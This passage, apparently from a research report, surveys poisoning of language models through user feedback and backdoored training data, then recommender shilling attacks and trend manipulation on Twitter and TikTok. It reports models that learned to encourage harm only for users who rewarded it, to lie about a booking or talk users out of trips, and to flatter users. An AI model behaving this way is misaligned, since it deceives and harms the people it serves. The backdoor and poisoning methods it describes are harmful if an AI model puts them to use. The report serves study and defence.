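In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker who can only write prompts and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could change what a model tells everyone. The model writes every answer, so the attacker gets a false statement into the training data by writing prompts that the model will sometimes answer with that statement, then giving those answers a thumbs-up.

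The attack works best when the model gives the false answer only some of the time. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the false one with probability p. If p is close to 0, the attacker rarely gets a chance to reward the false answer, and if p is close to 1, a vote changes little because the model already gives that answer. In a simple model of the training, the average shift toward the false answer per request is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

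The MIT-led team, which first posted its work in July 2025, mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Most of the training used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate positive and negative votes. For each vote, KTO tries to reduce:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. The term z measures how far the model has moved overall, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Training makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, but this effect weakens once the model has moved a long way. The formula doesn't include the date of the vote, so any recency weighting has to come from the developer's choice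 of which votes to train on.

The main training set had 2,000 examples, 200 (10%) of which were poisoned. A public collection of rated answers stood in for other users' feedback.

To find an upper limit on the attack's effect, the researchers first assumed that the attacker had direct access to the training data, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. After training on false statements, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

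The ordinary user's attack had weaker and more varied effects:

| What the attacker promoted | Type of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Two choices | 5% | 51% or 65% |
| False financial news | Two choices | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | Two choices | – | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | – | 60% |

The 65% figure came from a version of the attack that also included the attacker's target question. TinyMMLU scores in the invented-animal tests stayed around 60%, so a routine test of general ability would not have detected the attack.

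The attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false option from 5% to 51%, which is about what guessing between two options would produce. The model therefore ended up with no clear preference for either. The result for financial news is stronger, although the model already chose the false headline about a third of the time before the attack.

The attack mostly failed when the model had to describe the animal or the news in its own words. Hillel and colleagues tried sets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% poisoned, but the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the answers contained the false claim. The attack did work for insecure code. The researchers suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to override existing knowledge with a new concept.

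They also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. They report a rate of 11% on multiple-choice questions, relative to the model before training, and 5% on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but the effect looks much smaller with DPO.

These experiments used datasets built to imitate an attacker's activity, not votes on a live service. The researchers call the changes persistent because they outlast the attacker's conversation. They didn't follow the attack with further rounds of honest feedback, so it's unclear whether the changes would survive the next update. The results are also harder to apply to Composer's loop, which infers rewards from how people respond to its work, because *LLM Hypnosis* tested only explicit votes.

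### The number of poisoned examples, or their share

The attacker's share of the weight determines how far an average moves, but language models seem to behave differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attack with 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

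The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. In one set of runs, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

As with image networks, clean data without the trigger probably did little to correct the backdoor. The way developers add clean data also matters. If every training step averages over a batch of B examples, a single poisoned example with gradient g moves the weights by roughly:

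change from one poisoned example ≈ −η × g / B

If a developer adds clean data by taking more steps, this figure doesn't change. Larger batches, however, increase B and weaken each poisoned example, unless the step size η grows as well. Souly and colleagues used a constant batch size of 32 in their main fine-tuning runs and 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their fine-tuning results don't rule out that large batches would dilute an attacker's examples in a loop like Cursor's. The formula is only a guide, because many training programs rescale their steps automatically.

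Hillel and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. This suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, at least when the model has two choices. The open-ended tests don't distinguish the effect of number from that of share. With KTO, false claims about the animal or the news appeared only in the set with both the most poisoned examples and the highest share, and the researchers reported the insecure-code result for only one mix of data.

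Even the favourable result comes from an experiment far from the scale of a live service. In the invented Composer cycle, 100 poisoned interactions would make up 0.04% of the data, about one twenty-fifth of the 1% used in that experiment.

Two papers from 2026 show that the success of a poisoning attack depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026) tried to make a small model, Qwen3-4B, produce hidden tool calls in response to a trigger. Across 161 runs, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it commonly did so only from about 1,000. The paper concludes that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not their share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so the paper tested dilution over a much narrower range than Souly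 and colleagues' fine-tuning runs did.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) comes closer to the feedback setting. It used DPO on preference pairs, 10% of which favoured an answer with a negative stance towards AI. After training, two models preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. But they expressed that stance much less often when answering new prompts. One possible explanation given in the paper is that DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another without necessarily making it likely to write either. That would also fit the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended results in *LLM Hypnosis*. The paper didn't vary the number of poisoned pairs, so it doesn't show whether a fixed number would be enough.

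### Early, late or spread out

Souly and colleagues also varied when the poison arrived, though they did so with ordinary training examples rather than user feedback. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and placed the poisoned examples at the start, at the end or throughout the training:

| Position of the poison | Constant step size | Steadily falling step size |
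|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Most effective | Most effective |
| At the end | Similarly effective with 100 or more poisoned examples | Ineffective |
| At the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

With a constant step size, late poison worked much better than early poison because later clean training weakened the early backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the early backdoor's success rate was close to zero. But concentrating the poison at the end worked no better than spreading the same amount throughout, so an attacker with access to the whole period would gain nothing by waiting. A falling step size removed late poison's advantage, as one would expect from Wang and Chaudhuri's schedules.

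In one exception, with only 20 poisoned examples and a constant step size, the attack could work when those examples came at the start but not when they came at the end. The researchers suspect that the clean fine-tuning had made the backdoor harder to learn, but they have no good explanation.

In a separate experiment on pretraining, installing a backdoor took more poisoned examples in total when the poisoned batches contained a higher proportion of poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to train on the poison for a certain number of successive steps, and denser batches provide fewer steps for the same number of examples. If they are right, an attacker who put hundreds of votes into one large update might achieve less than one who spread them over several.

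A long history of clean training gave little protection. The researchers took three checkpoints of the Pythia language model, trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and gave each the same poisoned batches at the same step size. After four batches, or about 4,000 poisoned sequences, all three had learned the backdoor well. In an equal-weight average, four times as much history would have made the same poisoned batches about a quarter as effective.

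When clean pretraining continued from the last checkpoint, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On a logarithmic curve, going from 100 clean steps to 1,000 removes about as much as going from 10 to 100, whereas an exponentially weighted average reduces the weight of old data by the same fraction at every step. The step size was at its lowest in this test, which probably slowed the forgetting. Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. For the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%.

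No public experiment appears to have varied the freshness of user feedback while keeping the poisoned votes the same. Hillel and colleagues trained on fixed sets of votes. A direct test would give the same poisoned votes to several models that differ only in how much old feedback they keep, and then measure the effect over later rounds of honest voting.

### Feedback that goes wrong without an attacker

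Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on user feedback, but their users were not trying to poison it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and simulated the users with other language models. In each round, they used KTO to train the model on positive and negative reactions to its latest version, much as in an on-policy loop.

In conversations resembling therapy, 2% of the simulated users were "gameable", which meant they gave good feedback when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as substance abuse. The other 98% rewarded appropriate advice. The model learned to use details in the conversation to distinguish the two groups, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the gameable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

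The majority's feedback didn't prevent the harmful behaviour because it concerned different conversations. A small group's share of the data can therefore understate its influence. If nobody else asks about a subject, an attacker who votes on it may supply most of the relevant feedback, just as 300 fake ratings do more damage to a product that few people rate. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the harmful behaviour stayed confined to the group that rewarded it.

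Williams and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour by mixing in safety data, but it remained even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training set. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In a travel-booking task where the booking tool always failed, the filter stopped the model from lying that it had made the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

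A related failure occurred on a live service on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the update's fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory might each have contributed too.

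OpenAI didn't publish a test that separated these causes. The episode is good evidence that votes from ordinary users can help push a deployed model in a direction its developer doesn't want, but it doesn't show whether the age of the votes or the data mattered.

### Tay and the lack of confirmed cases

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of users corrupting a chatbot. The company released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but didn't identify the vulnerability.

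Tay made some of the offensive posts because users asked it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter as people talked to it, but the company didn't explain in its apology whether the system retrained on their messages or only stored them for use in later replies. The incident shows how quickly a group can abuse a public chatbot, but it isn't a confirmed case of data poisoning.

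There also appears to be no confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a deployed language model through its feedback system. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can rarely see what a company trains on and could easily mistake a subtle change in a model's answers for an ordinary error.

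## Recommender and ranking systems that favour fresh signals

Most of what a recommender system learns from is what people click, rate and watch, and anyone who can open an account can add to that data. The system's operator has much less choice about using it than a chatbot's developer, who can choose not to train on users' reactions.

### How a recommender learns from behaviour

A recommender records which users interacted with which items. These signals can be explicit, such as star ratings, or implicit, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. Many systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar records.

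One common form of it, matrix factorisation, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. To predict how much a user will like an item, it multiplies the two lists together, number by number, and adds up the results:

predicted rating = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + …

The x's belong to the user and the y's to the item. Training adjusts both lists until the predictions fit the known ratings. Items that appeal to the same people end up with similar lists, and the system recommends the items the user hasn't seen that have the highest predicted ratings. Newer systems often treat a user's history as a sequence and predict the next item, much as a language model predicts the next word.

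*TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends live-stream shopping adverts at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. In training, the system gives more weight to examples that led to a cart click or an order than to brief visits, so fake accounts that only click would presumably influence it less than fake accounts that buy.

### Where recency enters

The simplest way to favour fresh signals is to reduce the weight of ratings as they age, as the invented ratings site does. Training frequently on new interactions has a similar effect. According to *Rec-Distill* (2026), industrial recommenders generally train first on a stored batch of data and then on a live stream.

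*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. After batch training, the system keeps learning from users' actions as they arrive. It sends updated parameters for individual users and items to the live service about once a minute, and the shared layers once a day. It also deletes entries for users and items that have been inactive for a set period.

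To measure the value of fast updates, Liu and colleagues used seven days of data on clicks on adverts. They trained a model on the first five days and simulated live updates over the last two. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the model ranks an advert someone clicked above one that nobody clicked:

| Time between updates | AUC |
|---|---|
| No updates | about 79.4% |
| 5 hours | 79.66% |
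| 1 hour | 79.78% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% |

Updating every five hours produced more than half of the gain, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points. Frequent updates may matter more in practice, since a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models showed improvements of 14% to 18% over batch training, although that test didn't compare different update intervals.

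The update interval determines how soon a fake click can affect recommendations, but not how long the effect lasts.

Netflix occasionally trains *GenPage* (2026), a model that composes a user's whole homepage, on a broad span of past data. Between these runs, it continues training the model each day from the previous day's checkpoint, using the newest day's data mixed with a sample of older data. Mixing in older data is a form of replay, and it would dilute a one-day burst of poisoned data. A design in *Real-time and personalized product recommendations for large e-commerce platforms* (2025) instead retrains each weekend on the week just ended, in effect a one-week sliding window.

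Recent actions can also affect recommendations through the model's input. In a live test of *GenPage*, a user's latest actions quickly changed what the model recommended to them, and the effect faded after a day or two. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a fake account's latest clicks would at first affect only what that account sees. They would affect other users once the system trained on those clicks. An attacker could reach other users sooner by inserting actions into those users' histories, but that requires far more access than opening an account.

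Trending lists measure how unusual an item's current activity is. A simple trending score divides an item's clicks in the past hour by its usual hourly number. If an item normally gets 10 clicks an hour, 90 fake clicks in one hour raise its score from 1 to 10. Spreading those 90 clicks over 90 hours raises the score to only 1.1, and adding all 90 in one hour to an item that normally gets 10,000 an hour raises its score to only 1.009. Attacks on this kind of score are therefore much more effective when the fake clicks arrive in a burst and the target is obscure.

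### The age of a vote and the age of a story

All of these methods depend on the age of the signal. Other systems favour new items, whatever the age of the votes for them. Hacker News, a forum where users submit and vote on links, is a well-documented example. GitHub user amix (2013), in *Hacker's news ranking algorithm*, gives its formula as:

score = (votes − 1)/(hours + 2)^1.8

Here "hours" is the time since someone submitted the story, and subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote. This version leaves out part of the calculation. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) examined the source code that the forum released and found that it also raises (votes − 1) to the power 0.8, so each extra vote adds a little less than the one before. The difference is large enough to matter:

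| Formula | Ten votes after 1 hour | A hundred votes after 12 hours | Newer story's score divided by older story's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 1.25 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Released code | 0.80 | 0.34 | 2.4 |

In the released code, the older story would need about 289 votes to rank as high as the newer one does with ten. Someone with a few fake accounts would therefore gain the most by using them in a story's first hour.

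However, the formula gives no extra weight to recent votes, so at the twelve-hour mark a vote from the first hour counts the same as one from a minute ago. The early vote has more effect only because it also raised the story's position in the hours between, when other people might have seen it and voted.

The live site applies further rules. Shirriff recorded the top 60 stories every minute for several days, and reports in *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) that the formula was mostly accurate but that about 20% of front-page stories carried a penalty. Some penalties depended on the website or on words in the title, and others applied to stories with more comments than votes. The code released in 2009 already ignored votes from accounts that looked like sockpuppets (Sybil accounts). The site also had a detector for voting rings, groups of people who vote for one another's stories.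 Shirriff later heard that this detector had wrongly penalised the article about penalties, which fell off the front page within minutes.

Giving each extra vote less weight doesn't necessarily help against a small early burst. According to *about ranking* (2019), the discussion platform Lemmy uses the same decay with age but takes the logarithm of the votes to keep early popularity from snowballing. Under this formula, the story with ten votes after an hour scores about nine times as high as the one with a hundred after twelve. The logarithm greatly weakens a burst of thousands of votes, but it gives a handful of votes on a new story more influence.

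### Fake profiles

The standard attack on a recommender is to create accounts whose activity promotes a chosen item, called the target. Researchers call this a shilling attack, after the shills who pose as satisfied customers. If every fake account rated only the target, the accounts would be easy to spot and would resemble few real users, so the attacker also gives them ratings for other items. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) and *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describe the classic types:

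| Type | What the fake accounts rate besides the target | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Items chosen at random | Almost nothing |
| Average | Other items, each at its average rating | Average ratings |
| Bandwagon | Popular items, at the highest rating | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Items that a particular group likes | That group's tastes |

The extra ratings disguise the fake account, and they can also tie an unknown item to a well-known one, because a recommender links items that the same people click on. Suppose 1,000 people have viewed a pair of headphones and 20 of them (2%) also viewed a certain case. If 50 fake accounts view both, the rate rises to 70 out of 1,050 (6.7%), and the site may start showing the case to everyone who views the headphones.

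Recency weighting would make this link much easier to create. If the site counts only the past day, when 40 real people looked at the headphones and one of them also looked at the case, the same 50 accounts raise the rate from 2.5% to 57%.

Early attacks followed fixed recipes. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* that defenders could detect these attacks once they had worked out the pattern. In newer attacks, the attacker chooses ratings by solving an optimisation problem. The attacker trains a substitute recommender on whatever data is available, adds fake profiles, measures how often the substitute recommends the target, and adjusts the profiles to raise that figure.

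### What a few fake accounts can achieve

Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, designed an attack on matrix factorisation. They estimated how much removing each real user's data would change the prediction for the target item, picked the 400 most influential users, and designed the fake profiles to get the target recommended to those users. In the main tests, the attacker knew all the ratings and the model's settings, and each fake account rated the target and 20 other items.

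*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has only part of the data and doesn't know which model the site uses. To promote a target item, the attacker uses a second item, the trigger, which is easier to promote to the people the attacker wants to reach. Fake accounts promote the trigger and also interact with the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two and some of the trigger's exposure passes to the target.

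The table gives results against matrix factorisation. Exposure means the share of real users who got the target in their top ten recommendations in the influence-based attack, and the share of a chosen group who got it in their top 20 in IndirectAD:

| Attack | Dataset | Fake users | As a share of users | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-based | Yelp | 58 | 0.5% | 0.15% | 22.6% |
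| Influence-based | Amazon Digital Music | 44 | 0.5% | 0.17% | 15.2% |
| IndirectAD | Amazon Books | 10 | 0.1% | 0% | 1.14% |
| IndirectAD | Steam | 15 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.83% |
| IndirectAD | MovieLens | 3 | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |

The fake accounts in the Yelp test had more influence than their share of users suggests. Yelp's 25,229 items averaged about 20 ratings each, so 58 fake ratings would make up 74% of the total for a typical target.

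A detector reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of their own attack and removed every account it flagged. With 0.5% fake users on Yelp, exposure fell from 22.6% to 4.7%, still 47 times the level without an attack. With 3% fake users, exposure fell only from 54% to 40%.

IndirectAD's results are much smaller in absolute terms. The percentages for Amazon Books are consistent with a target group of about 1,050 people, so 1.14% would be about 12 people, reached with ten fake accounts. When the target group was a random third of users instead of people with similar tastes, exposure reached only 0.40%. The MovieLens results are also close to the noise. Without an attack, exposure was 5.4% in one set of runs and 5.8% in another, a larger difference than the 0.4 points a single fake user added.

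Mao and colleagues compared IndirectAD with an earlier fake-profile attack. In the main test on Amazon Books, the earlier attack gained no exposure. In a later experiment on the same dataset, with random target users and the same share of fake profiles, it reached 0.31% and IndirectAD reached 0.74%. Using a trigger item seems to help, but the advantage varies a lot between experiments.

### Experiments on timing

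Both studies trained the recommender on a fixed set of interactions that already contained all the fakes, which is the usual approach. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, define an attack as adding malicious data to a dataset and training the model on the result. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) notes that researchers usually measure attacks by the number of poisoned samples, without accounting for when they arrived. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024), whose attack alters real users' histories, states that the attacker finishes before training starts.

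Such experiments show that fake profiles work, but not whether a burst works better than a slow attack, how quickly the effect fades, or whether recency weighting makes it worse.

Mao and colleagues came close to testing one of these questions. They worried that an attacker's public dataset might be several years old, so they designed the fake profiles using half the data and tested them on a model trained on all of it. But they divided the data by user instead of by date, so their test shows that the profiles still work when the site has users the attacker hasn't seen, not that they still work after tastes have changed.

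LOKI, an attack from *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020), targets recommenders that predict a user's next click. It uses reinforcement learning to choose each successive item in a fake click history. Retraining a real recommender after every attempt would take too long, so LOKI trains on a simulator and estimates how each fake history would change the model. It promoted the target items better than all the attacks it was compared with. The order of clicks within each fake history matters, but the experiment doesn't test whether the attack's effect depends on the histories arriving in one day or over a year.

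*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack that runs over several rounds. The attacker uses what the recommender shows the fake accounts to plan the next round, so the attack needs no inside information. This is closer to how someone would attack a live service. However, the reported results count the fake accounts from every round together, so they don't show what would happen if the recommender gave the early ones less weight by the end.

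No published experiment appears to keep the fake interactions the same and vary only when they arrive or how quickly the recommender forgets. The Amazon and MovieLens datasets include the timestamps needed for one, and *KuaiRecV2* (2026) provides a month of data and a training program that updates a recommender one day at a time, starting from the previous day's model. A researcher could add the same fake histories on a single day or spread them over two weeks, then track the target's exposure each day. Repeating this with different amounts of old data mixed in would measure the effect of recency directly.

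Until someone does this, the best guide is the share of an item's ratings that are fake. Suppose a recommender trained on only the latest tenth of Yelp's ratings, which would leave about two real ratings for a typical item. The 58 fakes would then make up 97% of the item's ratings instead of 74%, so dropping older ratings would add little to an attack that already supplies most of them. For an item with 2,000 ratings, the fakes' share would rise from 3% to 22%. Recency weighting therefore probably matters most for popular items, which a long history would otherwise protect, but the published attacks that worked best targeted items with few ratings.

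### How real users can keep an attack going

On the ratings site, honest ratings gradually corrected the average because the fake ratings didn't change what later buyers thought of the product. In a recommender, fake clicks also change what people see. A burst of fake clicks can move an item onto many people's screens, and some of them will click on it. Those genuine clicks can keep the item recommended after the fake ones have lost their weight.

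Recommenders create such loops even without an attacker. *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations* (Bhadury and Rungta, 2026) describes "massive popularity feedback loops" on short-video platforms, where the model recommends popular items and so generates more training data about them. The paper's method, developed at Google, changes how much different examples count during training. In live tests, people were more satisfied and watched more fresh content. The paper is good evidence that the loop exists in a large, continuously trained system, but it doesn't test whether fake clicks can start one.

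A simple model shows how the loop could work. Suppose a site gets 10,000 genuine clicks a day, and a click's weight halves every seven days. An attacker adds 300 fake clicks for one item, which gives it about 0.28% of the total weight. Assume an item's share of exposure equals its share of the weight, and people click this item 80% as often as the average item they see.

Each day, the item loses 9.4% of its weight to age, and new clicks from real users replace 80% of that loss:

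| Days after the burst | Weight of the fake clicks | Weight of genuine clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 7 | 150 | 113 | 263 |
| 14 | 75 | 155 | 230 |
| 28 | 19 | 157 | 176 |
| 56 | 1 | 102 | 103 |

The fake clicks still have a half-life of seven days, but the item's total weight now takes about 36 days to halve. If people clicked the item as often as the average one, it would never lose the position that the fake clicks gave it. The attack works best for an item that people quite like but wouldn't otherwise have found, and works badly for one they ignore, because few genuine clicks replace the fake ones.

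In this model, the 300 fakes eventually bring in 1,200 genuine clicks. Real users replace 80% of the fakes' weight as it fades, then 80% of that, and so on, which adds up to four times the original number. This total doesn't depend on the half-life. A site with a one-day half-life would give the item about 1.5% of its exposure at first, five times as much as with the longer half-life, and half of the genuine clicks would arrive within a week instead of five weeks. Recency weighting would therefore help an attacker who needs attention by a certain date, but make no difference to one who only wants as many clicks as possible.

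Real systems don't share out exposure so evenly. If a site shows only the top 20 items, a burst that lifts an item to 21st place gains it no exposure. The larger initial share on a site with a short memory could therefore determine whether the feedback loop starts. Penalising old items limits the loop. On Hacker News, a story's score falls as it ages even if votes arrive at a steady rate, so a loop can't keep it on the front page for long.

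The loop also makes an attack harder to undo. An operator who deleted the fake clicks on the first day would remove all of the item's unearned weight. After four weeks, deleting them would remove only 19 of the 176 units, or 11%. The rest would come from real people who clicked on the item after the site showed it to them, and no check for fake accounts would flag their clicks.

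## Manipulation campaigns against live ranking systems

Experiments on recommenders rarely vary the timing of an attack, but people who manipulate live services often time their attacks carefully. The best-documented campaigns mostly targeted scores calculated from recent activity, such as trending lists and recent-review ratings, rather than trained models. They are good evidence of how a burst of activity can affect a ranking that favours recent signals, but weaker evidence about data poisoning.

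### Fake trends on Twitter

Twitter's trending list showed everyone in a region the same topics and refreshed every five minutes. The company never published the exact formula, but *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) quotes a description by Twitter staff. According to that description, the ranking depended on how many tweets used a term, how varied the tweets and their authors were, and how far the volume had risen above normal.

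Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues found in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019) that attackers in Turkey had been exploiting Twitter's trending list since 2015. The attackers made hundreds of accounts tweet the same phrase almost simultaneously, then deleted the tweets, usually within ten minutes. The list still counted deleted tweets. In 71% of the cases the researchers timed, every attack tweet had been deleted before the phrase started trending.

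Deleting the tweets hid the attack from other users and from the owners of hijacked accounts, many of whom still used their accounts. To observe the scheme directly, the researchers created an account and let the attackers take it over. The attackers used it to post and delete 563 tweets in six months.

The attack tweets were easy to recognise because they combined the target phrase with random Turkish words. Elmas and colleagues searched an archive that holds 1% of all tweets, along with notices of deletions. They classed a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four of these tweets and the attackers had deleted more than 45% of them. Four tweets in the sample correspond to about 400 on Twitter. In a test on hand-labelled trends, the rule flagged no genuine trends and missed about 1% of the fake ones.

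One study found 19,485 fake phrases and 108,682 accounts that promoted them between June 2015 and September 2019. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47% of Turkey's daily top five and about 20% of the top ten worldwide. The true shares were probably higher, since the study used a 1% sample, which misses some attacks.

In at least 91% of cases, the attack created the trend from nothing. Fake phrases typically reached the list about five minutes after the tweets appeared, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. They stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 for other trends that entered in the top ten.

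Recency weighting let these attacks succeed with few tweets. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) describes a case from February 2023 in which 200 accounts posted a phrase within a single minute and took it to first place in Turkey and eighth in the world. Among genuine trends for which Twitter gave a tweet count in 2019, the median was about 27,000, so 200 tweets would hardly have registered in a ranking by the day's total. Twitter also failed to check for deletions, a separate flaw that made the attack harder to see.

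### What a place on the list was worth

Schlessinger and colleagues used the fake trends to measure how much attention the list itself produced. A genuine trend usually reflects an outside event, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the event or to the list, but the fake trends had no such event behind them. The researchers took 418 fake trends from July 2019, removed the attackers' tweets and accounted for people who had seen the phrase from someone they followed.

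The results, together with similar data from India, showed that trending raised the number of new tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes, which was only about one extra tweet a minute. This count excludes people who read the phrase without tweeting, so it understates the audience.

The response also varied widely. A café's advertisement attracted only the attackers' accounts. A slogan meaning "Syrians get out" spread widely among real users, many of whom were objecting to it. The tweets that started it had disappeared, which misled researchers in at least five academic studies. Genuine reactions can therefore outlast a burst, as in the feedback loop described for recommenders, but only if the subject provokes people.

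### Deleting the accounts

Elmas and colleagues reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020. *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered* (2021), published by EPFL, the Swiss university where they worked, reports that Twitter acknowledged the flaw both times, but declined to change anything after the first report and stopped answering after the second.

Twitter did remove or disable the accounts in bulk, on at least six occasions from June 2018. Elmas's follow-up study traced the share of Turkey's daily top five trends that were fake:

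| Period | Average share of top five trends that were fake |
|---|---|
| June to September 2019 | 47% |
| May 2020 | 25% |
| November 2020 | 11% |
| January to November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |

The fall in 2020 may have come from better blocking or from lower demand during the pandemic lockdowns. The fall after November 2021 followed a purge that stopped more than 10,000 accounts, but half of it had reversed within a year. The attackers seem to have kept accounts in reserve or bought existing ones. Of the attacking accounts still on the site in February 2023, 65% had first joined an attack more than a year after they were created. Accounts that had attacked many times were no more likely to disappear than accounts that had attacked once.

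In early April 2023, the share of trends that were fake still varied between 9% and 35%. There appears to be no comparable measurement of trends on X (formerly Twitter) since then. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that buys fake engagement to test how platforms respond, found in its sixth annual test that X had removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions, but the test did not cover trends.

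Having many accounts doesn't guarantee an audience. After X blamed Chinese bots for stirring up American opposition to data centres, a Clemson University researcher found that most of the bots had received no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026).

### Volunteers who post at an agreed time

People can attack a trending list by coordinating their tweets, without using fake accounts or deleting tweets. During India's 2019 general election, organisers for the BJP, one of the leading parties, gave volunteers in WhatsApp groups a hashtag and a set of ready-made tweets. The volunteers posted them from their personal accounts at an agreed time. Schlessinger and colleagues report that 62 of 75 such campaigns trended across India the same day.

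Nobody tested the same tweets spread over a longer period, so the success rate doesn't measure how much the timing contributed. It is also unclear whether the campaigns count as attacks, because the volunteers were real supporters who presumably meant what they posted, and only the coordination was hidden.

### TikTok and Romania's presidential election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23% of the vote. Polls had put the little-known independent below 1% four weeks earlier and at 10.6% in the last days of the campaign. He had campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which has nearly 9 million users in a country of 19 million people. On December 6, after the government released intelligence notes alleging manipulation, the Constitutional Court annulled the result.

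Unlike the Twitter list, TikTok's main feed is a personalised recommender. The official reports on the election do not establish whether Monolith, the fast-updating system from TikTok's owner, ranked videos in Romania.

The fullest official summary is VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025). VIGINUM, a French state agency that tracks foreign online interference, relied mostly on the Romanian notes, TikTok's statements and press investigations. The report describes Telegram and Discord groups that told supporters what to post, and many comments praising Georgescu under popular videos, including those of rival candidates. The aim was to make Georgescu's name look like a rising topic so that the feed would show related videos to more people.

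Sources disagree about how many accounts were involved. The Romanian intelligence service said that about 25,000 had become very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated from 2016 and had done very little until November 11, 2024. TikTok told the European Commission on December 7, 2024, that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of such a network, according to the US House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026). EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, reported that at about that time TikTok had announced removing only 78 accounts promoting Georgescu, with 1,781 followers between them.

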